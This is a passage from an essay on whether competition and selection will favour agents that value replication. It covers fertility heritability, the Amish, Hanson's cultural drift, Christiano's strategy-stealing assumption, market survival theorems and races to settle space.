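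*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) summarises twin studies that fit this pattern. Among Danish women, the heritability of fertility was close to zero before birth rates fell and between 0.4 and 0.5 while they were falling. Most estimates for modern populations lie between 0.2 and 0.4. The paper also cites data on Danes born in 1968–69. The 8.8% of them with at least four siblings had 15.1% of the cohort's births up to 1994. But the cohort was only about 26 by then, so some of that difference may be because people from large families start having children earlier.

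The link between parents' and children's family sizes may not stay strong. In France, according to *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?*, the size of the family a woman grew up in predicted the size of her own half as strongly for women born in the 1960s as for those born in the late 1920s. Most comparable studies elsewhere found a stable or rising link, so France may be unusual.

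### What Collins and Page assume

The United Nations models fertility in countries where it has already fallen as hovering around a long-term average. Collins and Page replace that part of the model with the breeder's equation, using a heritability of 0.3 and a generation of 30 years. World fertility in 2095–2100 then comes out at 2.21 instead of 1.82. For Europe the figures are 2.46 instead of 1.83, and for North America 2.67 instead of 1.85. World population in 2100 is 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. (The UN has since lowered its own projection, to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.)

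Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the selection differential is always 1. In their model, once a country's fertility has fallen, it therefore rises by 0.3 children a generation, or one child a century, whatever level it starts from, and nothing in the equation stops the rise. Real fertility might rise this way for a few decades, but we can't learn from the model whether it will, because it has no term for people coming to want fewer children.

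Collins and Page assume that no new shock or way of life will push fertility down, though they admit that such shocks have been regular in the past. They suggest that few may be left, since contraception is already effective, child mortality is close to zero and women already work at nearly the same rate as men. The Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?* calls the idea highly plausible, though full of strong assumptions.

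Collins and Richards (2012) made an earlier forecast of this kind in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*. They proposed that a then-recent rise in fertility in developed countries was the start of a broad increase towards above-replacement levels, but fertility in those countries has since fallen to the record lows mentioned above. This doesn't refute the underlying theory, because with a heritability of 0.3 selection would have added only about 0.14 children in 14 years, which a cultural decline could easily hide. It does suggest that selection is a poor guide to fertility over a decade or two.

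### Can culture keep fertility low?

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) explicitly model cultural change in *Correlations in fertility across generations*. They distinguish a person's inherited preference for a large or small family from the way of life the person adopts. In their model, people can't adopt a low-fertility way of life until they have seen one, so a population can keep having large families even though 80% of its members would prefer small ones. When someone introduces the new way of life, it spreads quickly and fertility collapses.

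Whether fertility recovers depends on how reliably children inherit their parents' preferences. In the first model, they inherit them reliably. The minority who still want large families after seeing the alternative have more children, who also want large families, and high fertility eventually returns. In the second model, inheritance is less reliable and several preferences can affect family size, so people keep adopting new low-fertility ways of life. Fertility can then stay low for as long as culture produces new ways of life faster than selection adapts to them.

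Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, reach a similar result without any novelties. They count only women and divide them into two types. A high-fertility woman has *F* daughters on average, where *F* is above 1, and each daughter has a probability *p* of becoming a high-fertility woman herself. If nobody moves in the other direction, the high-fertility group is multiplied by *p* × *F* in each generation, so it shrinks whenever

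*p* × *F* < 1.

In their main example, high-fertility women have an average of 1.2 daughters and low-fertility women have 0.33. 80% of the daughters of high-fertility women stay in the high-fertility group, and 25% of the daughters of low-fertility women join it. Without the daughters who join, the high-fertility group would shrink by 4% a generation, because 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. With them, about three quarters of women are high-fertility in the long run, but the population still shrinks by 1.3% a generation. So even when selection makes the faster replicators a large majority, their numbers can fall.

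All three teams accept that family size runs in families, but they disagree about whether something else keeps lowering it. Collins and Page assume that this effect has stopped, Kolk and colleagues show what happens if new ways of life renew it, and Arenberg and colleagues assume that a fixed share of children leave the high-fertility group in every generation. That last assumption is questionable because selection can act on the share who stay (*p*) as well as on fertility (*F*). If some families are better than others at keeping their children in the group, those families will make up more of it over time, and *p* will rise.

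Arenberg and colleagues also offer evidence that *F* is falling almost everywhere. They compared women born between 1950 and 1989 in 48 mostly developing countries, which account for about 60% of the world's births. The number of children women had by age 30 fell in all but two of these countries. It also fell in each of 16 groups within India, defined by region, religion, education and whether the women lived in a town. In the United States, completed fertility fell by about 20% among both religious and non-religious women between those born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

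This is good evidence about the next few decades, but less relevant to the very long run. A group that makes up a thousandth of the population and doubles every generation would not be noticeable in a national average, and the argument from selection requires only one such group.

### The Amish and the Hutterites

The Amish, North American Protestants who limit their use of modern technology, seem to be such a group. According to *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, their population grew from about 5,000 in 1920 to 280,000 in 2013. They had more than six children per family, so they grew even though a substantial number of people left. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College estimated their population at about 400,000 in 2024. Researchers usually estimate that around 85% of Amish children stay.

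These figures are roughly consistent. Six children per couple is three per parent, and if 85% stay, each generation is 2.55 times as large as the last. If a generation takes 28 years, the population doubles about every 21 years, which matches the growth from 2013 to 2024. At this rate the Amish would number 8 billion in about 300 years. The figure for 1920 implies faster growth than six children per couple could produce even if nobody left, so the early count was probably too low or families were larger then.

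In Arenberg and colleagues' terms, *p* × *F* is about 2.55, far above the threshold of 1. If families average six children, the group shrinks only if more than two thirds of the children leave. If 85% stay, it shrinks only if average family size falls below about 2.4 children.

Colleran's review suggests why the Amish have resisted the general decline in fertility. Low fertility spreads mostly through people other than one's parents, such as teachers, friends and prestigious strangers, and culturally isolated groups have less contact with them. But isolation may be harder to maintain for 100 million Amish than for 400,000. The Amish trade with a much larger non-Amish society and rely on its protection, which they couldn't do if they replaced it.

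A group's high birth rate may not last, even if the group stays distinct. The Hutterites, another Anabaptist group, are an example. Bostrom cites a 1953 survey in which the average Hutterite woman had nine children. The Hutterites opposed all birth control and saw a large family as a sign of divine blessing. Demographers who studied them in later decades found considerably smaller families, although the colonies had kept their religion and communal way of life.

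Even if the Amish came to make up most of the world's population, they would not be maximal replicators. They sing, worship, hold communal meals and look after the old, and some of these practices probably help to keep their children in the community. A secular liberal might regret such a future, but it would be full of friendship and family life. Selection here seems to favour a particular set of human values, including a strong attachment to children, at least in the next few centuries. That is very different from the ceaseless drudgery Bostrom describes, though the Amish, like the early farmers, may only be at an intermediate stage.

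### Hanson on cultural drift

In his later work, Hanson worries more about the present. He argues that there used to be many small cultures, and that famine, war and disease removed those with harmful customs. Today there are fewer distinct cultures, they change quickly, and wealth protects them from their mistakes. The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025), an interview with him, describes the resulting world monoculture as a historical anomaly. He expects that, with so little selection, norms will move away from whatever keeps a society going. He calls this *cultural drift* and sees falling birth rates as its clearest symptom.

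*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a sympathetic summary, gives Robin Hanson's forecast that innovation will stop in 50 to 100 years as population falls. The descendants of groups like the Amish and the ultra-Orthodox Haredim would then take centuries to build a new civilisation. On this forecast, the dream time would end because these groups had replaced today's civilisation, long before humanity ran out of atoms.

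In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, Hanson discusses Collins and Page as well as Arenberg and colleagues. He finds it suspicious that selection would reverse the decline now when it didn't rescue the ancient Greeks and Romans or prevent the decline of the last few centuries. The ancient cases are weak evidence, since fertility may have been barely heritable then, as it was among Danish women before the transition. The recent decline is stronger evidence. In a comment on the post, a co-author of the 2018 paper agrees the question is fair but replies that anyone who predicts a permanent decline must explain how culture can keep offsetting an effect that accumulates over generations.

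Hanson also argues that a recovery in fertility wouldn't solve the deeper problem of cultural drift. If the Amish or the Haredim took over, their culture would begin to drift too, and could lose the traits that had let them take over, unless they were better than we are at limiting change or preserving variety.

It's less clear that drift is bad. Hanson calls a custom maladaptive if it makes a culture less likely to persist and spread, and plenty of good customs might do that. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* makes the related complaint that if the worry is just that we would lose liberalism and technology, which we value, we need a theory of cultural evolution only to predict the loss, not to explain why it would be bad.

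### Replicators that copy faster than people

All of this evidence comes from humans, whose generations last about 30 years. Fashions, laws and technologies can change several times in that period, so culture has a good chance of changing behaviour faster than selection does. For software that copied itself every ten minutes, 30 years would contain about 1.6 million generations. A new way of life that discouraged copying would have to spread in minutes or hours to outpace selection.

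Human children also take about fifteen years to mature, and many people besides their parents influence them during that time. An exact copy of an adult mind would have the original's preferences from the start, so *p* might be close to 1. Bostrom points out that economic growth couldn't keep pace with uploads that copied themselves freely, and that any programme guaranteeing each a minimum income would soon go bankrupt.

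We therefore can't infer from fertility statistics whether such agents would restrain themselves as people have or multiply without limit. Humans have a long history of selection for sex and parental care, and Amish fertility builds on those ordinary desires. A program might have no wish to be copied, and the number of copies might depend entirely on the people who paid for the computers.

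## Must agents value replication in order to win?

The main reply to the argument from selection is that agents can multiply without wanting to, so having other aims need not be a handicap. An agent that loves art can acquire resources exactly as a maximal replicator would, and wait to spend them on art until competition has eased.

### The case for waiting

Suppose two agents can each grow by 5% a year, compounding continuously. One reinvests everything, while the other spends one percentage point on concerts and so grows by 4%. After 1,000 years, the first is ahead by a factor of e^(0.01 × 1,000), or about 22,000. But if the second holds no concerts until then, it keeps pace exactly. This also serves its own values, because it ends up with about 22,000 times as much to spend on concerts.

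In 2012 Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, applied this reasoning to the settlement of space. He imagined one civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy lives and a rival that wants only to expand. He argued that the first would be almost exactly as competitive, because it could expand at nearly full speed until it reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start creating happy lives. Its probes would have to carry an enormous amount of technical information anyway, so an instruction to build something worthwhile later might add one part in a billion to that information and might slow the probes by one part in a trillion. When the rival had travelled 10 billion light-years, the first civilisation would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. These figures are guesses, but it seems right that an aim hardly slows expansion if it is only an instruction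 for later.

Hanson agreed that this could work but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it.

Paul Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, generalises the argument. He claims that selection doesn't favour selfish agents over altruistic ones if both plan far enough ahead, since anyone who cares about the future has a reason to survive, gather resources and stop rivals from taking everything. He gives two reasons why history looks so different. First, animals don't plan backwards from distant goals, so evolution could make them multiply only through immediate drives, as it did with the warbler. Second, humans can't choose their children's values, so whatever a person wanted for the distant future has very little influence a few generations later. Foundations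 have a similar problem because they have to hire staff from the general population, whose values gradually replace the founder's.

Christiano thinks that if agents could overcome both limits, selection would favour patience. Patient investors would end up with most of the wealth, and people who cared about politics a century from now would use their influence to shape it rather than to win this year. He also thinks people's wishes about the distant future are fairly altruistic. A world shaped by humanity's combined long-term preferences might be 10 times worse by his standards than one shaped by his own, but probably not 1,000 times worse. He admits his impression of those preferences comes mostly from academics and intellectuals.

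In *The Future of Darwinism* (2013), Brian Tomasik accepts that strategic altruists might avoid extinction this way, but expects them to remain a minority. Corporations and states are strategic too, and he doubts that planning a million years ahead gives much advantage over them. An egoist who expects to live for billions of years also has just as much reason to care about the distant future as an altruist does. Tomasik also thinks that selection may remove the emotions behind much of today's altruism, even if the altruism of careful planners survives.

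I find no reply to Tomasik's main point in Christiano's essay.

A company that reinvests its profits every year because its shareholders want growth next year will grow just as fast as one with a million-year plan. Patience gives an advantage only over agents that spend. So if patient altruists start with 5% of the world's resources and everyone else who matters also reinvests, patience protects their share from selection but leaves it at 5%. *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a critique published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, is similarly sceptical that people with our values will gain disproportionate influence, and adds that even if they did, they might not make the future go well.

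### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano gave the general claim its name in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which is about competition between people and AI systems with other goals. The name comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy, and an extra move never hurts.

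The analogy with competition for resources goes roughly as follows. Suppose there are ten equally rich agents, one of which is a maximal replicator. If the other nine do whatever the replicator does, then by symmetry each agent can expect to end up with a tenth of everything, whatever it values. Together, the nine can then spend nine tenths of the world's resources on things other than replication.

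Copying the replicator's strategy works only if it produces *flexible* influence, meaning resources that are useful for almost any purpose, such as energy, knowledge and territory. If the best way to expand were to turn every planet into equipment that is good only for further expansion, an art lover who copied the strategy would have nothing left to make art from.

The agent that holds the values doesn't need to do the work itself. In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour and the parents supply the values. He thinks biological humans will probably be hopeless competitors for almost any job in the long run, but that their values could still compete if far more capable workers served them.

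### When is it safe to start spending?

Waiting for 1,000 years doesn't help for long if the race continues afterwards. If the music lover starts spending one percentage point a year in year 1,000, it will be behind by a factor of 22,000 in year 2,000. An agent that doesn't mind when its concerts take place has an odder problem. As long as its resources keep growing, it can always get more music by waiting another year, so it never holds a concert and behaves like a maximal replicator for ever.

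So the reply works only if the race ends. Shulman thinks it would, because the expansion of the universe means that only a limited number of galaxies can ever be reached. Once every reachable galaxy has an owner, agents can expand only into someone else's territory.

The owners then need to be able to keep what they have. Suppose each has a fixed income and an attacker must spend *k* times as much as a defender to take the defender's territory. An agent then has to spend a fraction *n*/*k* of its income on defence against a rival with *n* times its income. If the two are equally rich and *k* is 10, the music lover can spend 90% of its income on music indefinitely. If *k* is 1, it has to spend all its income on weapons, and could lose everything if it spends any on music.

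This simple model leaves out alliances and surprise attacks, but it shows why waiting and defensive advantage depend on each other. A music lover that had spent one percentage point a year from the start would face a rival with 22,000 times its income, and would be safe only if *k* were greater than 22,000. If it waits, it can be safe with a much smaller defensive advantage.

### What markets select for

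Economists have proved theorems about the related question of which traders keep their wealth in the long run. In *Market Selection*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) describe the usual hypothesis that traders who forecast badly lose money in financial markets, and that their beliefs eventually stop affecting prices.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, model traders who differ in their tastes, patience and beliefs. A trader's *discount factor*, β, is the weight it gives to the next period relative to the present one, so a more patient trader has a β closer to 1. Markets are *complete*, which means that traders can buy and sell a claim on every possible event. In the simplest version, where the same random process determines events in every period, each trader has a survival index:

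*s* = ln β − *I*, where *I* = Σ *p* × ln(*p* / *q*).

Here *p* is the true probability of an event, *q* is the probability the trader gives it, and the sum is over all possible events. *I* is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct and grows as they get further from the truth. Any trader whose index is lower than another trader's vanishes, meaning that its consumption falls towards zero.

Suppose traders bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Ann knows this, while Ben thinks the coin is fair. Each consumes a fraction 1 − β of their wealth every period and bets the rest in proportion to their beliefs, which is the best plan for a trader with logarithmic utility. If they are equally patient, heads multiplies Ann's wealth relative to Ben's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. In the long run, her wealth relative to his grows by about 2% a toss, because Ben's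 *I* is 0.020. After 1,000 tosses, she would typically be hundreds of millions of times richer than Ben.

Now suppose that Ann's β is 0.95 and Ben's is 0.98. Ann's index is ln 0.95 = −0.051, and Ben's is ln 0.98 − 0.020 = −0.040. Ben's is higher because his greater patience more than makes up for his false belief about the coin. Ann therefore vanishes even though she is right, and market prices come to reflect Ben's mistake.

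The economist Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that among equally patient traders who choose how much to save, those who predict accurately drive out those who don't. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extends the analysis to traders who learn. Other things equal, traders have an advantage if they update by Bayes' rule and started out treating the truth as possible. Among these traders, those who had fewer unknown quantities to estimate have an advantage.

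The survival index doesn't depend on how much a trader dislikes risk or how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, as long as these tastes meet some technical conditions. This fits Christiano's claim that selection favours patience over any particular aim. But patience here means spending less. A trader with logarithmic utility and a β of 0.99 consumes 1% of its wealth each period, and it will lose to an equally well-informed trader who consumes 0.1%. Even a small difference is eventually enough, since a β of 0.990 beats a β of 0.989 by a factor of about 24,000 after 10,000 periods.

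The theorem doesn't imply that markets lead to a world in which nobody consumes anything. Traders share out the whole supply of goods in every period, so when one trader saves, others consume more now and less later. Selection therefore changes who consumes but not total consumption. The total supply is bounded in the model, and Blume and Easley note that their conclusions may fail if it grows too quickly. Their traders also can't conquer one another. The model therefore describes a world in which property is already safe much better than it describes a race for unclaimed resources.

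The assumption of complete markets matters because people in such markets can lose money on their mistakes. Ben loses to an equally patient Ann because he can bet on the coin and accepts odds that favour her. If no one offered bets on the coin, his false belief would cost him nothing. Blume and Easley find that when markets are incomplete, tastes can affect survival and the selection hypothesis fails. They even describe traders who save too much because of their mistaken beliefs, and who therefore drive out traders whose beliefs are correct.

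Markets covering the distant future would surely be very incomplete. For example, people can't buy insurance against conquest or sign contracts with descendants who don't exist yet. So these theorems are at best weak evidence that patience and accuracy would decide who wins.

### Why copying a rival's strategy might fail

Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways. Most obviously, a rival that values only expansion may be willing to burn resources that anyone else would want to keep. He also gives several reasons that don't depend on such an extreme rival.

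How much each of these disadvantages matters depends largely on whether it recurs. An agent that grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly than its rival will have, after 1,000 years, 37% of what it would have had by keeping pace. If the gap is 0.001 percentage points, it will have 99%. A single loss of 10% leaves it with 90%, however long the competition lasts.

Moral constraints could repeatedly put an agent at a disadvantage, because one that refuses to lie, steal or break promises can't use the tactics of a rival that does all three. But others may prefer to deal with an agent they can trust, especially where contracts are hard to enforce. I expect the disadvantage to be greatest against a rival that doesn't need anyone's cooperation.

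The winning strategy might also be harmful in itself. An art lover who puts off art loses only time, but an agent that wants to prevent suffering can't simply wait if the most productive workforce is a miserable one. A reader of Shulman's post raised this worry about the probes. Shulman answered that probes consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for minds, so what they build later would matter much more. That answer is less reassuring for an economy in which most of the resources go into thinking. Carlsmith adds that the success of liberal societies over the past century is a small sample for concluding that decent political systems are the most competitive.

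Some agents have vulnerable beings to protect. If good values include keeping biological humans alive, someone has to maintain and defend a habitable place for them. The upkeep of one planet soon becomes trivial for an owner with a billion stars. Blackmail is a more serious danger, because a rival that could destroy the planet might demand far more resources than its upkeep requires.

Persuasion poses a different problem, because a doctrine that is unusually good at winning converts can spread even when its followers leave no more copies of themselves than anyone else. This spread appears in the transmission term of the Price equation. Competitors who copy the missionaries' techniques will still lack the doctrine's appeal unless they adopt the doctrine itself.

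Carlsmith's last worry is that reckless agents might win even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. Suppose 100 cautious agents grow by 20% a round, while 100 reckless agents each have an even chance every round of tripling their resources or losing everything. After five rounds, only about three reckless agents survive, but their combined resources average three times those of all the cautious agents together. After ten rounds, there is a 91% chance that no reckless agent survives. Reckless agents might therefore win a short competition but lose a longer one, unless the early leaders can use their advantage to shut everyone else out.

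Carlsmith concedes that he is free to choose the rival in each of these cases. It would be very surprising if no possible set of values had any advantage over ours, but the rivals that actually arise may have scruples and dependants of their own. In practice, it matters which kinds of agent are likely to exist, and we can't work that out from the general argument for strategy-stealing.

### Races that nobody wants

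Carlsmith distinguishes failures of strategy-stealing from races that leave every party worse off than some available alternative. Suppose two countries each have an income of 100 and spend 30 on weapons that only offset the other's, leaving each with 70. If they could verify a treaty banning the weapons, both would have 100 and be no less safe. Coordination can solve this kind of problem because everyone gains from the agreement, though working out how to verify and enforce it may be very hard.

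Now suppose one country wants weapons for their own sake. The treaty would deprive it of what it values, so it has no reason to sign. Its neighbour could try paying it to stop, but it would want to spend the payment on weapons. Unilateral restraint by the neighbour wouldn't persuade it to stop either, because it was never arming out of fear. The remaining option is to keep such agents from arising or becoming powerful, which has serious drawbacks of its own.

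Carlsmith thinks Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* doesn't separate these two problems clearly enough. The distinction matters for how hopeful we should be. Better technology for making and keeping agreements might be enough if all the competitors are like Alexander's rats, who would rather make art than scrounge, but it wouldn't be enough against agents that like scrounging.

Over time, though, a race that no agent wants might produce agents that do want it. An agent that enjoys building weapons may do slightly better in an arms race than one that builds them reluctantly, because it is never tempted to cut back. If such preferences vary and pass to successors, selection will gradually favour agents that value such activities for their own sake over agents that value them only as a means. Delay in reaching an agreement may therefore reduce the number of parties that still want one.

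### Will values and competition come apart?

If agents can put off spending resources on their aims without falling behind, competition eventually stops affecting what agents value. All the serious competitors behave alike while they gather resources, and their different aims matter only when they spend those resources. Some writers on AI call this the *decoupling* of values from competition, and they disagree about whether it will happen.

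Those who doubt that patient agents can win without valuing replication point out that waiting only makes sense for an agent that can rely on its successors. A music lover that saves for 1,000 years gains nothing if the agents that inherit the savings don't care about music. It therefore has to check each successor's values and avoid creating any that it can't check. An agent that is happy for almost any successor to have power can skip these checks and experiment more freely.

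The quantity *p* × *F* from the discussion of fertility illustrates the trade-off, where *F* is now the number of successors per generation and *p* is the probability that each keeps its maker's values. Suppose a careful agent creates 1.9 successors and 99.9% of them keep its values. Its type multiplies by 1.898 each generation. A careless agent creates 2.2, of which only 90% keep its values, so its type multiplies by 1.98 and grows faster than the careful type. If carelessness lowered *p* below about 86%, the careful type would grow faster instead. Selection may therefore favour some intermediate degree of care. In that case values would keep changing, and selection would keep acting on the new ones.

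Shulman answers that computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors, which makes accidental mutation far rarer than in living things. This seems right about copying, but competitive agents may also need to redesign their successors, and they would want to change everything except the values. An error-correcting code can't confirm that a cleverer program with a different structure has the same values, because it only checks whether two programs are identical.

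A commenter on Christiano's essay asked why we should expect patient planners with stable values to outcompete short-sighted agents whose values drift, or even to survive alongside them. Christiano replied that an agent that can't reason about the future seems like a weak competitor in the long run, unless it wins an irreversible victory first. The commenter then explained that the planners people manage to build in time might be too inefficient to survive against other designs. Christiano thought people would more likely than not get through the transition to machine intelligence with their long-term values intact, but he put the probability below 90%.

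History gives some support to the doubters. Countries whose colonies broke away have often had more lasting influence than countries that never risked founding any, and the most powerful societies today aren't those that police their members' opinions most strictly. However, no human society has been able to inspect its successors' values directly, so these examples may be weak evidence about agents that could.

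If technology ever stops improving, agents will no longer need to redesign their successors, and accurate copying will be enough to preserve their values. Until then, the agents most likely to win may be those that don't much mind what their successors value. This trait differs from wanting as many copies of oneself as possible, and agents with it can still care about many other things.

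## Would a race to settle space reward the fastest replicators?

An agent loses nothing by delaying consumption only if it can gather resources without using them up. The usual test case is space settlement, because distant stars have no owner yet and whoever arrives first may be able to keep them. If the fastest way to expand is to burn most of the resources found along the way, an agent that wants to have some left over will arrive too late.

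### Hanson's model of the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) treats space as nearly empty apart from scattered "oases" such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which launches more seeds. Each colony chooses how long to grow before launching, how fast and how far its seeds fly, and how hard to make them, since harder seeds are more likely to survive collisions with dust and cosmic rays. A colony that waits longer can launch more seeds, but they leave later. Faster or harder seeds take more resources, and fewer seeds survive a longer flight.

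If a colony launches *N* seeds and one in *A* survives the flight, it founds *N*/*A* new colonies, provided the seeds find free oases. At the very front, all the oases are free. Suppose a colony there launches a million seeds and one in a thousand survives. It could give up some of its thousand new colonies to gain speed, by launching earlier or aiming further. A lineage that does this pulls ahead of the others. The process stops only when nobody can go faster without dying out. So if each generation advances a distance *x* in a time *T*, the winning strategy maximises *x*/*T* subject to *N*/*A* ≥ 1. Under this strategy, on average, only one of the seeds launched from an oasis founds a new colony.

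Selection at the frontier therefore favours agents that advance fastest over those that leave the most copies per generation, even if advancing fastest means sacrificing nearly all their potential offspring. Suppose the risk per light-year is constant and one plain seed in a trillion survives. If hardening the seeds halves that risk, one in a million survives, so a colony would use up to a million times the resources to make each hardened seed.

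Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fall behind still have their ancestors' preference for being at the front, so they chase the front instead of building lasting civilisations. They use whatever supports rapid growth and ignore projects with slow returns, which might include collecting most of a star's light. The model predicts large regions with few inhabitants, vast unused resources and an occasional area that nobody colonised. Hanson suggests we could live in such a region. If so, astronomers should find a distant wall of activity and a nearby shortage of resources that support rapid growth.

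The first colonists may therefore leave much of the commons unused, and a more patient civilisation might follow and live on what they ignored. Hanson says that perhaps his most serious omission is slower waves with different preferences. A wave travelling at 79% of the first wave's speed would cover about half the volume in the same time, because 0.79³ is 0.49. How much it could do there depends on how valuable the remaining resources are and whether anyone defends them.

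The model assumes that colonists' values vary or mutate, that colonies are free to act on them, and that expansion lasts long enough for selection to work. It also assumes that technology has stopped changing and that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases. Enforcement would be especially hard when seeds travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. The first seed to land keeps the site, and the model ignores differences in how hard sites are to defend. Hanson (2008) later emphasised that the mix of personalities among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. A singleton that delayed settlement until it could enforce rules would make several of these assumptions false.

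### What a little extra speed is worth

Suppose one fleet travels at speed *v*₁ and another leaves *d* years later at a higher speed *v*₂. According to Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, the later fleet arrives first at a distance *L* if

*L* × (1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂) > *d*,

where *L* is in light-years and the speeds are fractions of the speed of light. A fleet at 0.808 of light speed that leaves 1,000 years after one at 0.800 overtakes it after 80,800 light-years. By then the slower fleet has been travelling for 101,000 years and the faster one for 100,000. That distance is less than the width of our galaxy, so in a race to other galaxies the faster fleet would win nearly everything.

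A small gain in speed could therefore justify great waste. Suppose the faster fleet gets its extra 1% of speed by burning 90% of the resources at every site. It ends up with nearly all the sites and a tenth of their original resources, while the slower fleet gets almost nothing. If both fleets burn 90% and split the sites evenly, each keeps 5% of the total resources, whereas each would keep 50% if they agreed not to burn any.

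The energy needed to go faster rises steeply near the speed of light. Increasing a probe's speed by 1%, from 0.800 to 0.808 of the speed of light, takes only about 5% more energy. Going from 0.99 to 0.9999, also a 1% increase, multiplies the energy needed by about 11, and no amount of energy could add another 1% after that. Dust and radiation may set a lower practical limit. Once all the probes travel at the same top speed, the left-hand side of the formula is zero, so a fleet that leaves later never catches up, and burning more fuel doesn't help.

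Sandberg gives a reason to expect competitors to reach such a ceiling before they leave. Over a billion light-years, a gain of a billionth of light speed is worth waiting a year for, so it makes sense to keep improving the ships until technology matures. He also finds that reaching top speed takes fairly few resources on a cosmic scale. Our solar system has enough resources to launch probes at 87% of light speed. Even for probes so fast that ordinary background radiation becomes a hazard, a civilisation would have to harvest a region only 464 times as wide. That is 100 million times the volume, but still small compared with the reachable universe, which contains about 10²² stars.

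Sandberg therefore doubts that settlement on this scale would waste a large share of the resources. Unlike Hanson's seeds, which make many short hops, his probes fly directly to distant galaxies, so selection has fewer generations in which to change what the settlers want. But competitors at the ceiling might still waste a lot on extra probes, sent in case a rival's probes fail on the way. Sandberg also warns that groups can't enforce agreements once they are far enough apart, so bad rules at the start could lead to major waste later.

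A race to settle space doesn't necessarily reward haste. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with most of a solar system's resources sets off at 0.83 of light speed for a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group that can manage only 0.55 would take 361 years if it went directly. If it first settles nearby systems and uses their resources for a faster launch, it arrives after 214 years. The richer group could have won by doing the same, so the poorer group's advantage comes from investing first. In the cases Hanson can solve, his colonists also wait to leave until growth at home has begun to slow.

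### Why expansion can't keep up with population

Even if no resources were wasted, space wouldn't relieve the pressure of an unchecked population for long because, as Bostrom noted, expansion brings in resources only at a polynomial rate. A civilisation that expands at nearly the speed of light for *t* years controls a sphere with a radius of almost *t* light-years. If matter is spread evenly, the civilisation's resources are proportional to *t*³, so they grow by 3/*t* a year, which is 0.3% after 1,000 years and 0.003% after 100,000.

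Between years 1,000 and 2,000, the sphere's volume would grow by a factor of 8. A population growing by 1% a year would grow by a factor of about 22,000, so resources per head would fall by a factor of about 2,750. Even cubic growth eventually stops at the limit of the reachable universe, about 16 billion light-years away.

Most of the population would also live far from the frontier. Only 3% of a sphere's volume lies within the outermost 1% of its radius, and the agents in the other 97% would have no unclaimed stars nearby. For them, as in any crowded world, secure property matters more than fast copying. If property is secure, an agent that multiplies without limit only makes its own descendants poorer.

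### Agents that only want to grow

Fleets that burn 90% of their resources would usually prefer to keep them for some other use. In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith considers agents that have no other use for them, which he calls "locusts", a name he came to regret because it makes them sound like pests. Locusts want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, a locust might burn it for a 1% boost on the way to the next. Even an agent that cares only about making paper clips wouldn't want to do that, because it would have nothing left to make them from.

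An art lover and a paper-clip maker could therefore agree to stop burning galaxies, and both would end up with more. A locust has no reason to join them, just as the country that wanted weapons for their own sake had no reason to sign a treaty.

This argument rules out a bargain in which locusts stop being wasteful, but perhaps not every bargain. If a war would destroy a fifth of the disputed resources, a locust that wants to maximise its total consumption might prefer a fixed border. But a border wouldn't satisfy a locust that cares mainly about speed, and it would be hard to trust any locust's promise across millions of light-years.

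Carlsmith isn't sure that a universe full of locusts would be worthless. Locusts that face serious competition would need spaceships and great intelligence. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, they would be conscious. Their world might also contain a changing variety of strategies instead of endless copies of one design. But he thinks the chance of a terrible outcome is large enough that we shouldn't simply let it happen.

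### How safe are settled systems?

Locusts do much less damage if other agents can hold on to what they settle. In the forum discussion of Carlsmith's talk, one commenter put the probability that space favours defence at about 80%, and inferred that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. Distance favours defence because an attacker has to send its forces a very long way. Whoever arrives first can therefore devote a small fraction of the resources to defence and be fairly safe unless the attacker commits far more.

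The 20% figure assumes that locusts take nearly everything if attack is easier than defence, and nearly nothing if defence is easier. But a defensive advantage would also protect territory that locusts already hold. If they reach a tenth of the territory first and keep it, the expected loss rises to 28% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1). So even with perfect defences, the loss depends on how many locusts there are at the start and how fast they travel.

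The commenter's 80% estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, and another reader in the thread complained that it had too little explanation. The commenter acknowledged as a major counterargument that the most efficient structures in space may be large and unable to dodge, so defenders might have to choose between efficiency and safety. Some weapons might also destroy resources without capturing them, for example by making stars explode. The most extreme example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread and destroy everything it reached. The commenter thought it about 40% likely that agents could cause something like this. That would be compatible with a defensive advantage as the commenter defines it, which depends only on whether an attacker can capture resources easily.

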